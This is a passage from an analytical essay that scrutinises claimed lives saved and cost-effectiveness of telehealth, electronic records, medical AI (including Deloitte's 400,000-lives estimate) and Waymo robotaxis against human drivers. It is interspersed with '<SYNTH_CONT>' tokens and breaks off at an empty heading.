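*Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions* (Henderson, Knapp and colleagues, 2013) calculated what telehealth cost for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained. Equipment and monitoring cost an average of £1,847 per patient per year, and patients gained 0.012 QALYs, equivalent to about four days in full health. The incremental cost was £92,000 per QALY. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on value for money, normally accepts £20,000 to £30,000. At a threshold of £30,000, telehealth had an 11% chance of being cost-effective.

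The QALY figure seems to conflict with the 45% fall in deaths because it took no account of that fall. Henderson and colleagues calculated it from 965 patients with complete data, including questionnaires filled in a year after joining, so it covered only survivors. The other study measured mortality. Counting deaths within the year would still not have made telehealth cost-effective. Someone who would have died halfway through the year gains six months by the end of it, so 37 such people per 1,000 patients gain about 18 years in total. Even if they spent all that time in full health, the ICER would fall only to about £36,000.

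Most of the benefit of averting a death comes in later years, so the next table roughly extends the evaluation. It assumes that each person saved gains 3 QALYs (for example, five years at 60% of full health) and that telehealth adds £1,100 to the cost of each patient's care, as the published ICER implies. It leaves out the cost of caring for survivors in later years.

| Assumed fall in deaths | Deaths averted per 1,000 patients | QALYs gained per 1,000 patients | Cost per QALY |
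|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | £92,000 |
| 10% | 8 | 37 | £30,000 |
| 45% | 37 | 123 | £9,000 |

On these assumptions, telehealth is a bargain if the headline claim is true, and it would still meet NICE's upper limit if deaths really fell by only 10%. The case for telehealth therefore depends almost entirely on the mortality result, which is the finding that researchers trust least. The £92,000 figure is not evidence that telehealth is poor value if it saves lives.

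The cost per QALY also depends on the patients' initial risk. Steventon and Bardsley (2012), in *The impact of telehealth on use of hospital care and mortality*, note that about half of the telehealth patients were at low or moderate risk of an emergency admission. Among the people outside the trial who were matched to the control group, 2.9% died in a year. At that rate, a 45% fall in deaths would prevent 13 deaths per 1,000 patients instead of 37, and the cost per QALY would rise from £9,000 to about £22,000.

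Henderson and colleagues estimated that cutting equipment prices by 80% would lower the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) only to £52,000, because most of the money went on staff and support. They estimated that the ratio would have fallen to £12,000 if the monitoring centres had also worked at full capacity.

### The rollout

In November 2012, after the journal paper had appeared, the UK Government's *UK to be 'world leader' on health technology, says Hunt* (2012) repeated the 45% figure without its interval. Health Secretary Jeremy Hunt said 100,000 more people would benefit from telehealth in 2013, starting in seven "pathfinder" areas.

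Pulse (2013), a magazine for family doctors, asked the pathfinders about their progress. The five that could answer had just over 8,000 users between them. About 6,000 of these were in Worcestershire, which also counted telecare, while one district had 21. A doctor helping to run the Cornish scheme said that many clinicians saw telehealth as "a solution looking for a problem" and were not confident enough in the evidence to go ahead. Building Better Healthcare's *NHS scraps plans for widespread telehealth deployment* (2013) reports a warning that the organisations paying for telehealth often saw none of the savings.

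By September 2013, 2,368 patients in the pathfinder areas were using the devices. NHS England, which had taken over the programme, dropped the plan for 100,000 users and described it as "an ambition rather than a target". The campaign became Technology Enabled Care Services, which helps local health bodies buy and evaluate such equipment, according to Digital Health's *Keogh calls for TECS support* (2014).

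| Telehealth users | Deaths averted a year at the trial's full effect |
|---|---|
| 3 million (the campaign's aim) | 111,000 |
| 100,000 (the plan for 2013) | 3,700 |
| 2,368 (actual, September 2013) | 88 |

Adjusting for low uptake alone cuts the implied headline figure by more than 99.9%, before any correction for doubts about the trial. Low uptake does not show that telehealth does not work, but doctors who did not use it because they found the evidence weak may have been right. If so, wider use would have cost more money without averting many more deaths.

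### Other trials of telemonitoring

A trial of 1,653 people with heart failure, which Steventon and colleagues cite in their 2012 paper, found no significant effect on deaths or hospital use. Steventon and Bardsley mention another trial in which more patients died with telehealth than without it. An Australian study, *Impact of At-Home Telemonitoring on Health Services Expenditure and Hospital Admissions*, came closer to the English result. It reported about 41% fewer deaths than expected, but it was not randomised, and the estimate is based on 8 deaths, when the researchers expected between 13 and 14.

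Results for hospital use are also mixed. *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring* pooled studies of equipment that alerts staff automatically. Admissions fell by an average of 9.6% across six studies, but two other ways of pooling the evidence showed no clear difference. In an Australian pilot trial, *Cost-effectiveness of personalised telehealth intervention for chronic disease management*, hospital care cost $6,550 less per person with telehealth, but the service cost more than it saved.

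The most useful comparator may be a cheaper form of telehealth. *Cost-effectiveness of telehealth for patients with raised cardiovascular disease risk* evaluated an English service that cost an extra £138 per patient and produced a gain of 0.012 QALYs, or about £11,500 per QALY. The Demonstrator produced the same gain for eight times the extra spending per patient. The cheaper service's patients were at risk of heart disease and stroke but did not all have a serious long-term illness, so the result does not prove that it would have suited the Demonstrator's patients. It does suggest that gains of this size need not cost over £1,000 per patient a year.

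### Electronic records and computerised ordering

American hopes for electronic health records rested on a 2005 forecast by Richard Hillestad and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* estimated that such records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. It also predicted that *computerised ordering*, in which doctors enter prescriptions and tests into software that can check for mistakes, would prevent about 200,000 cases of harm from medicines in hospitals each year. This is a surrogate outcome, since most such cases are not fatal.

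In their forecast, Hillestad and colleagues assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors would adopt electronic records over about 15 years, that the systems would exchange data, and that staff would use them well. Where earlier studies had found no benefit, they generally blamed poor implementation. They may often have been right, but this reasoning meant that disappointing results could hardly lower the forecast. Companies that sold such systems, including Cerner and General Electric, helped pay for the research.

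In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology* (2013), two other RAND researchers, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, revisited the forecast. They found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, while annual US health spending had grown by $800 billion. Spending might have grown more without electronic records, so the rise alone is weak evidence against the forecast. Kellermann and Jones blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and hospitals that had not reorganised their work around the new technology.

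Each of these explanations affects a different part of an audit. Slow adoption reduces the total national benefit, but a hospital that has the system should still benefit, so slow adoption can't explain mixed results among hospitals that had already adopted one. Poor design is a fault in the technology, and wider adoption would spread it. If the problem is how hospitals organise their work, the software may be sound, but the cost of retraining staff and changing routines should be counted in its price.

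Two studies of children's hospitals show how much the introduction of a system can matter. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Yong Han and colleagues, 2005) covers children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Before computerised ordering, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after it began, 36 of 548 died (6.6%), about 21 more than the earlier rate would predict. After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.94–5.55).

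The researchers attributed much of the result to the hospital's routines. The hospital had introduced the software throughout the building in six days and, at the same time, moved medicines from the intensive care unit to a central pharmacy. Staff could no longer order treatment before a child arrived, and entering an order took longer than writing one by hand. These changes could delay treatment by minutes, which can be fatal for a critically ill child.

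Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found the opposite at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California. Their *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (2010) reports a 20% fall in the death rate, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero. Because both studies compare a hospital with its own past, other changes could have contributed to either result. The Pittsburgh study also counted only transferred children, who were the most likely to suffer from a delay, whereas the Californian study counted all children in the hospital, most of whom could safely wait a few minutes for an order.

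## The estimate that AI could save 400,000 European lives a year

*The socio-economic impact of AI in healthcare* (Biundo, Pease and colleagues, 2020), published by the consulting firm Deloitte in October 2020, estimated that AI could save 380,000 to 403,000 lives and €171 billion to €212 billion a year in the European Union. Most of the lives saved would come from remote monitoring. England's rollout of that technology reached 2,368 patients, while the government had hoped for three million. MedTech Europe, the trade body for makers of medical devices, commissioned the study, and Intel, Johnson & Johnson, Medtronic and ResMed helped fund it.

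The estimate is now six years old and covers only technology that was already in use somewhere in 2020, but it is still cited. The trade body MedTech Europe announced in 2020 that 400,000 lives "can potentially be saved annually". It repeated the number in a 2022 flyer, *AI in medical technologies*, and its web page *Artificial Intelligence* still carried it in late 2025. The savings figure is still cited too. *A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026) mentions a claim of €212 billion for Europe, which matches the top of Deloitte's range, as one that needs checking against the evidence.

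About 4.7 million people a year were dying in the EU when Deloitte made the estimate, so AI would have to prevent roughly one death in twelve.

### What makes up the total

| Type of AI | Lives saved a year | Uses with their own figure (upper estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Wearables | 298,000–313,000 | Predicting falls: 1,800 |
| Monitoring | 39,000–42,000 | Predicting seizures and other events: 22,000; checking that patients take medicines: 20,000 |
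| Imaging | 36,000–41,000 | Breast cancer: 16,000; better scans with less radiation: 11,600; chest X-rays: 1,900 |
| Personalised apps | 6,000–7,000 | Weight loss: 7,000 |

Wearables account for 78% of the upper total but are the least detailed part of the estimate. Biundo and colleagues list seven uses for them and give a number of lives saved for only one, predicting falls. That leaves about 311,000 lives for the other six, which include glucose monitors for diabetes, activity trackers for surgical patients and a camera that patients swallow.

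Heart failure probably accounts for most of the 311,000. It is common and deadly, and Biundo and colleagues attribute up to €36.9 billion of the €50.6 billion that wearables might save to it. They do not publish the number of lives saved in heart failure, so this is an inference. If it is right, about three-quarters of the headline figure comes from a single use of AI.

### How Deloitte calculated it

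For each use of AI, Biundo and colleagues looked for a published percentage effect on deaths and multiplied it by the EU's total annual deaths from the relevant condition. This amounts to setting three terms in the audit formula to 100%: the share of deaths the system could affect, the share of people it reaches, and the share of its outputs that somebody acts on. It also treats the last term, deaths caused by errors and changes in behaviour, as zero.

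The paper behind the estimate shows the full arithmetic for only one use of AI, and that arithmetic concerns money. Robots that fetch supplies could do 30% of the work that nurses do away from patients, which takes up 25% of their time. Europe has 3 million nurses with an average salary of €34,646, so the saving comes to €7.8 billion a year (the main text has €7.4 billion). This assumes that every nurse in Europe has a robot's help and that the robots cost nothing. It also counts freed time as savings, although a hospital saves on salaries only if it employs fewer nurses. If nurses spend the time with patients instead, the benefit may be just as real, but the hospital won't have saved any salaries to pay for the robots.

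The same method yields an estimate that AI could prevent up to 16,000 of about 85,000 breast cancer deaths a year, or 19%. Many of the women who die of breast cancer in any year were diagnosed years earlier, and others are too young or too old to be offered screening. Reading this year's mammograms better can't help either group this year. An audit would exclude those deaths before applying any percentage.

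The percentages come from sources that vary widely in quality. Biundo and colleagues say they used "peer-reviewed articles, reports, articles and blogs", and the appendix includes manufacturers' product pages, such as Medtronic's for its glucose monitors and camera pill. The estimate that checking whether patients take their medicines would save 20,000 lives rests partly on a news story about a phone app, with a headline about a 50% improvement in a "small study". Taking medicines more reliably is a surrogate outcome, and the number of deaths it prevents depends on the medicine.

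Adding up the categories can also count the same life more than once. The estimate includes the prediction of heart failure under wearables and again under monitoring, as one of the events that AI might foresee. It then adds lives saved by software that reminds the same patients to take their medicines, so one patient could be counted three times in a year.

Biundo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They leave out the price of the technology, the computer systems it needs, staff training and the cost of reorganising care, and they tell readers to treat the results as "the size of the potential rather than net benefits". That is a fair defence against the charge of hiding costs. It is a weaker defence of the number of lives saved, because even an estimate of potential has to start from evidence that the technology prevents deaths in the people who use it.

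### The sources behind the wearables figure

In heart failure, the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. Patients often get worse gradually as fluid builds up, so a sensor that detects the decline early might give a doctor time to adjust their medicines and keep them out of hospital. The idea is reasonable, and several companies sell systems based on it.

The appendix lists four sources for this use. One is about predicting epileptic seizures, and another is an older article on the economics of treating heart failure with drugs and implants. Only the other two are about AI for heart patients.

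The first is *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Cardiovascular Diseases*, a 2020 review by Romiti, Vinciguerra and colleagues. One of its five authors was affiliated with Deloitte. The review reports that machine learning could use data from a wearable chest patch to forecast when heart failure would worsen. It also cites a trial in which a pressure sensor, surgically implanted rather than worn, cut hospital admissions for heart failure by 33%, but neither result is a reduction in deaths.

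The second is a manufacturer's web page, Boston Scientific's *HeartLogic Clinical Data*. HeartLogic is software that combines readings from several sensors in an implanted defibrillator or similar device, so it isn't a wearable either. In a 2017 study of more than 900 patients, it detected 70% of episodes of worsening heart failure, with a median warning of 34 days. The current version of the page adds a later study of 200 patients, whose hospital admissions for heart failure fell by 67% compared with the year before. That study had no control group. If many of the patients joined after an unusually bad year, regression to the mean would account for some of the fall. Boston Scientific states in a footnote that HeartLogic's "impact on clinical outcome has not been established".

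A detection rate of 70% can't be turned into a percentage of deaths prevented without knowing what doctors do after an alert and how well that works. Later research on this has had mixed results. *Impact of Multisensor CIED-based Heart Failure Monitoring on Mortality, Heart Failure Hospitalizations* (Zwaenepoel, Kluft and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of implants that combine several measurements. Its search, which ran up to July 2024, found no prospective study of whether HeartLogic or either of its two commercial rivals reduces deaths. One study followed 392 patients before and after doctors switched HeartLogic on, and the share who died or went into hospital with heart failure fell from 22% to 11%. But patients had to survive the first period to be counted in the second, so this comparison can't show whether the software prevents deaths.

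Five studies of custom-built systems measured deaths. The most favourable was IN-TIME, a randomised trial of 716 patients, in which 3.4% died within a year with monitoring and 8.7% without it. The other four, two of them also prospective trials, found no clear fall in deaths. Pooling all five gives 35% fewer deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% fewer to 6% more.

A newer trial, summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026), was less encouraging. Doctors at 52 US sites put a small monitor under the skin of 711 patients with heart failure. For half of them, chosen at random, nurses responded to signs of rising risk with diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. The treatment was safe but did not reduce cardiovascular events. A Danish randomised trial of HeartLogic itself may give a clearer answer, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Danish Pragmatic Randomized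 Trial to Evaluate the Effect of HeartLogic-Guided Management* lists it as still enrolling.

### Recalculating the heart-failure figure

The audit formula starts with the number of deaths. A European survey cited in *Heart failure in the elderly* found that in the median country 1.9% of people have heart failure and 14.5% of those patients die within a year. Applied to the EU's roughly 450 million people, these rates imply 8.6 million patients and about 1.24 million deaths a year from all causes among them. The true number could easily be a third higher or lower, because countries define and record heart failure differently. If heart failure accounts for nearly all of the 311,000 lives, AI would have to prevent a quarter of all deaths among these patients.

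The calculation in the next table is more cautious. It is based on the assumption that a wearable works as well as the implants in the five pooled studies. This is generous, because an implant has better access to the heart and a patient can't forget to put it on.

| Step | Multiply by | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people with heart failure | | 1,240,000 | Survey rates applied to the EU |
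| Among patients like those in the studies | 50% | 620,000 | Assumed |
| Patient has a monitor and uses it | 20% | 124,000 | Assumed |
| Staff act on the output | 100% | 124,000 | Already reflected in the study results |
| Averted | 35% | about 43,000 | Pooled estimate |

The table includes the first 50% because the studies covered people with implants such as defibrillators, most of whom have weakened hearts. About half of people with heart failure have hearts that squeeze normally but fill poorly, and the results may not apply to them. The table subtracts nothing for harm because the American trial found the approach safe.

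The result, 43,000, is about 14% of the 311,000. That would still be a very large benefit, more than Deloitte's upper figure for all medical imaging. But the estimate depends heavily on the effect on deaths and the share of patients who use a monitor, both of which are uncertain.

| Effect on deaths | 10% use a monitor | 20% use a monitor | 40% use a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% fewer | 37,000 | 74,000 | 149,000 |
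| 35% fewer | 22,000 | 43,000 | 87,000 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% more | −4,000 | −7,000 | −15,000 |

Even the best case in the table is less than half of what Deloitte's total seems to require. Reaching 311,000 with the pooled effect of 35% would require monitoring patients who account for 72% of all deaths with heart failure, including the many for whom nobody has shown a benefit. The bottom rows also matter because the studies do not rule out that monitoring saves nobody, and the American trial makes that more plausible.

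The claim of 400,000 lives saved every year is at best true only of the first year. About half of people with heart failure die within five years of diagnosis, so someone whom a monitor saves this year is still quite likely to die in the next few. If monitoring permanently cut the death rate by a quarter, deaths would fall by a quarter in the first year and then start to rise again, because more patients would be alive and at risk. Eventually the number of deaths a year would again equal the number of new patients. The real benefit is that patients would live longer, so it should be counted in years of life.

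### How quickly hospitals start using AI

The 20% in the calculation is a guess. Deloitte didn't need one because it assumed that everyone has the technology. A programme in the English National Health Service (NHS) gives some idea of how long hospitals take to adopt AI. In 2023 NHS England set aside £21 million to introduce AI for chest X-rays and scans in 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. The tools were meant to pick out urgent cases for a specialist to look at first and to highlight possible signs of disease, including lung cancer.

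Angus Ramsay and colleagues at University College London studied the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics in NHS services in England* (2025). Agreeing contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools with patients. Staff had to connect the software to old computer systems that differed between hospitals. Clinicians had little time for the project, and some were sceptical of AI. Trusts did better where they had dedicated project managers and could share expertise with their neighbours.

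About 65% of the trusts had started using the AI, with national funding and support. That is far better than the telehealth rollout, but it is an upper limit on uptake within the programme, because a trust counts as a user even if its radiologists hardly look at the AI's results. The programme also didn't include every trust in England. A forecast for the whole EU should assume a lower share for the first few years and include a timeline for the rest.

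Delays of this kind can happen even when the software is good and doctors want to use it. Euronews' *Doctors want more AI, but their hospitals are struggling to keep up* (2026) describes clinicians adopting AI faster than hospitals can handle. Delay postpones every benefit in the forecast, while the project managers and the work on old computer systems have to be paid for from the start. Biundo and colleagues left out these costs.

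### What economic evaluations support

Since 2020 health economists have published many studies of whether particular medical AI systems are worth their cost. Most reach a favourable answer. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 117 of them for the journal Value in Health in 2026, and a majority reported that AI saved money or was cost-effective. In a review of AI for precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient, 89% of base-case analyses were favourable, despite signs of optimism in the methods. (The base case is the result under the assumptions that the researchers think most likely.)

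Godoy Junior and colleagues caution that only 28% of the studies counted the cost of implementing the AI, such as installing it and training staff, and 57% counted the cost of running it. Current practice has no installation costs, so leaving them out always favours the new system.

Omitting a few small costs can make a loss look like a saving. Suppose an AI system saves a hospital €10 of doctors' time per scan, and its licence costs €4 per scan. A study that counts only these two items finds a saving of €6 per scan. But installation and training cost €300,000, which adds €3 per scan when spread over five years at 20,000 scans a year. If following up the AI's false alarms costs another €4 per scan, the system costs €11 to save €10. A reader of the study would have no reason to suspect that its result was wrong.

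Economists often evaluate AI systems before they are ready for clinical use. Godoy Junior and colleagues graded each system on a nine-point scale of readiness, and 63% were at level 4 or 5, still in early development. An economist evaluating such a system usually has no patients to observe, so the study has to take the AI's accuracy from a test on stored images and assume that doctors will follow its advice and that treatment will work as well as it normally does. Accuracy may be lower in a hospital with different scanners or patients, and doctors may overrule the AI when it is right. Economic models can allow for these problems, but Godoy Junior and colleagues often found uncertainty analysis inadequate and validation insufficient.

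Van Kessel's review is a more direct check on Deloitte's savings. It covers 98 evaluations, of which 36% clearly favour the AI. Van Kessel sorted the results by whether a technology improves health and whether it lowers costs, which is a stricter test than most individual studies apply. A system that improves health but costs more is classed as unclear, even if a payer using a normal cost-effectiveness threshold would buy it, so the remaining 64% are not all failures. Van Kessel concludes that the evidence can't yet support claims of savings in the hundreds of billions.

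Poor studies do not explain all the favourable results, however. Of the 51 evaluations that Van Kessel rated as high quality, 44% clearly favoured AI, which implies that under 30% of the rest did. One possible reason for the difference is that careful economists tend to study the more promising systems. Another is that quality ratings depend on sound modelling and clear reporting, so a study can rate highly even if nobody has tried its AI system in a hospital.

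Both reviews used CHEERS-AI, a checklist of what an economic evaluation of AI should report. It adds questions specific to AI to an older health economics checklist, which covers items such as the comparator, the costs included and the uncertainty in the results. A study that ignored training costs can still meet a reporting standard by saying so. A good score therefore means that the researchers explained how they reached their answer, but readers still have to decide whether to believe it.

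Defenders of medical AI can reply that people buy AI for particular healthcare uses, and that good studies do find value in some of them. Van Kessel agrees, and adds that AI in randomised trials frequently improves results or matches current care. AI that only matches current care is still useful if it costs less or can be used where specialists are scarce. Newer systems might also achieve more than a weak calculation from 2020 could show.

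In a model by Gomez Rossi and colleagues, dental software preserved teeth for longer and cut the lifetime cost of care from €342 to €320 per tooth. They included a fee of €8 per use, based on what it costs to develop and run such software, and the AI remained the better choice until the fee passed €16. For AI for eye disease in Brazil, they assumed a fee of only 8 reais (about $3.40), but the AI was still not worth its cost. Applying either result to every use of AI would make a European total badly wrong.

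## Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Advocates of driverless cars run the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website that keeps a live count of the deaths that robotaxis (driverless taxis) could have prevented in Washington DC since 1 January 2023. A 2020 law required the city's transport department to complete a safety study by late 2022, but it missed the deadline. In December 2025 a council member refused to advance a bill that would have let companies offer rides without a driver. The department published some of its research the next spring in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (2026), with recommendations to follow.

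### Four deaths a year, or two

The sum behind the counter is short:

52 deaths × 85% × 10% = 4.4, or about 4 deaths averted a year

The 52 is the number of road deaths in Washington in 2024 (the site also gives 50, which makes little difference). The 85% is the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo's researchers found over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles. The 10% is the share of the city's driving that robotaxis would take over.

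The site lists only 25 deaths for 2025, and the same calculation with that figure gives 2.1. Deaths in a single city vary a lot from year to year. The site's seven-year average is 38, which would give about 3.

The 10% measures uptake, and the site's creators call it conservative. But they report that all ride-hailing, including services such as Uber and Lyft, makes up about 7% of driving in the city's core. To reach 10%, robotaxis would have to replace all of those cars and then grow further. Washington's drivers cover more than 3 billion miles a year, so a 10% share would be over 300 million miles. That is more than Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from the start of the service to June 2026, across all five areas covered by its safety data.

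The start date matters even more, because the counter applies the full 10% from the first day of 2023, when Waymo offered public rides only in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo did not begin testing in Washington until April 2024, with safety drivers. By March 2026 the site had counted 135 road deaths since the delay began, about 11 of them preventable under its formula. About 6 of those 11 occurred before Waymo's first test in the city.

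The site's own chart suggests a better counterfactual. Waymo took 5 months to go from testing to public service in Atlanta and 15 in Austin. At Atlanta's pace, Washington would have had robotaxis from September 2024, and the count by March 2026 would be about 4. At Austin's pace it would be between 1 and 2. An advocate could answer that Waymo might have come earlier if the city had finished its study on time. That is possible, but it could not have arrived with a tenth of the traffic. (Whether officials are to blame for deaths that a faster decision would have prevented is a moral question, which no version of the sum can settle.)

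The remaining figure, 85%, is for injury crashes. The site's creators acknowledge that they extrapolated it to deaths, so injury crashes are a surrogate outcome.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

From 2021 until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact between their cars and something else to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report crashes at all. The reporting threshold is now closer to the one for human drivers, but companies are still more likely to report every crash that meets it. Comparing reported crashes per mile would make robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are relative to human drivers. Waymo therefore compares only crashes serious enough to produce similar records for both, such as those that injure someone or set off an air bag.

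To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage figures from the counties where Waymo's cars operate, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They then make two adjustments that both raise the estimated rate.

One adjustment is for location. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, and robotaxis spend more of their time there than human drivers do. In an invented example, people have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, so they average 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 3.4, the human crash rate on the same mix of streets. If the fleet had 1.6 crashes per million miles, its rate would equal the human average before the adjustment and be 53% below the benchmark after it. Waymo introduced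 this adjustment in a November 2024 update, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). It seems right in principle, since the aim is to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on those streets. Crashes are also more common per mile late at night, but the mileage data do not allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

The other adjustment is for unreported injury crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. This is a national estimate, and the true share in Phoenix or San Francisco may differ. Waymo does not apply the adjustment to crashes that caused serious injuries or deployed air bags.

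Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The next table shows the numbers of crashes calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports.

| Crashes (whoever was at fault) | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

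Without the correction for unreported injuries, the second row would show about 696 expected crashes and a reduction of 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of Waymo's advantage. The first row has only three crashes against 58 expected, but that gap is too large for chance to explain. Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

The reductions in crashes are largest where human drivers make the worst mistakes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

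### A second opinion from insurers

Waymo's employees did the research behind these figures, so a check by outsiders is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published one in July 2026. Waymo corrects for unequal reporting by adding missing crashes to the human side, whereas Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed trivial ones from the robotaxi side. They read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They assumed so if an air bag went off, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

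Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, only 22% met this test or might have. Waymo's cars in driverless operation accounted for 64 of them, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 such crashes.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
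| Human crash rate | Weighted towards streets where Waymo drives | Average for the whole urban area |
| Unreported crashes | Adds them to the human injury count | Drops minor crashes from the robotaxi count |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Police-reportable crashes of all kinds | – | 68% fewer |

The 68% figure is lower, but it covers a broader set of crashes, including many that caused only property damage. For injuries, the two methods give almost the same result. The different periods don't seem to matter much either. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper from Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles, nearly the same driving as the IIHS study, and reports 79% fewer injury crashes.

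In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The type of crash probably explains some of this gap, and location probably explains much of the rest. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including the suburbs, although the robotaxis drove mostly in the dense city. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo had 4% more crashes than human drivers, but this was based on very little driving.

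Both studies rely on Waymo for mileage figures. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors mostly don't, so these results can't be extended to Tesla or Zoox. Anyone using a counter like Washington's is in effect assuming that whichever company arrives will drive as well as Waymo.

### Why deaths remain uncertain

Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. Over 271.3 million miles, that rate gives 3.4 deaths. Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes.

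The journalist David Zipper reported the same two crashes in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), when Waymo's published total was 127 million miles. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this was one death for every 64 million miles, which was worse than the national average. The same calculation now gives one for every 136 million miles, which is better than the average. The rate fell because the cars drove further without a third fatal crash, which could have happened even if they had not become safer.

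A commenter on The Argument calculated that, with a count of two deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying number runs from 0.24 to 7.2. That range extends from 93% fewer than the 3.4 expected deaths to more than twice as many. Even zero deaths would not quite have proved a lower death rate, because the interval for a count of zero reaches 3.7.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts each death once, however many cars were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average (an assumed figure), human-driven cars would have been in about 5 fatal crashes over the same distance. The difference in roads favors Waymo, because the national rate includes freeways and fast rural roads, while Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles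 per hour or less. Neither correction moves the result outside the interval.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. At the national rate, drivers would cause 25 deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars were in 12 fatal crashes, the interval would run from about 6 to 21, entirely below 25, and they would pass. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries. It also points to its own simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, which is encouraging but not independent. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

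### Involvement and fault

The number of fatal Waymo crashes appears to have stayed at two through June 2026. An article in City Journal describes three Waymo crashes with a death or serious injury in 220 million miles, two of them fatal, and the total was still three at 271.3 million miles. Waymo can leave a crash out of this category if it hasn't been able to get the police report, so the count may still change.

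In January 2025, a Tesla going 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars stopped at a red light in San Francisco. The Tesla killed someone in one of the cars, which bumped an empty Waymo that was also waiting at the light, according to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026). In the other fatal crash involving a Waymo, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist. Vital City, a New York policy journal, reported in August 2026 that nobody had ever found Waymo at fault in a crash with a death or serious injury.

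Later crashes follow a similar pattern. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car in Los Angeles hit a woman crossing the street in July 2026 and then swerved into a Waymo. The same month, a driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach struck a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into a stationary Waymo (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the federal report).

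An audit that excludes crashes in which the robotaxi was not at fault must do the same for human drivers, because the human benchmark also includes many blameless drivers. Legal fault is also a poor guide to whether a better driver would have avoided the crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, other cars ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, so how a car drives seems to affect even the crashes that other people cause.

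Still, the two fatal crashes are a reason not to apply the 95% reduction to deaths. If Waymo's cars cut involvement in fatal crashes by that much, we would expect only about 0.2 over the whole distance, not two. The difference could be bad luck, or it could be that people driving at speeds like 98 miles per hour account for a large share of deaths and a robotaxi stopped at a light can't avoid them.

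### Which drivers would robotaxis replace?

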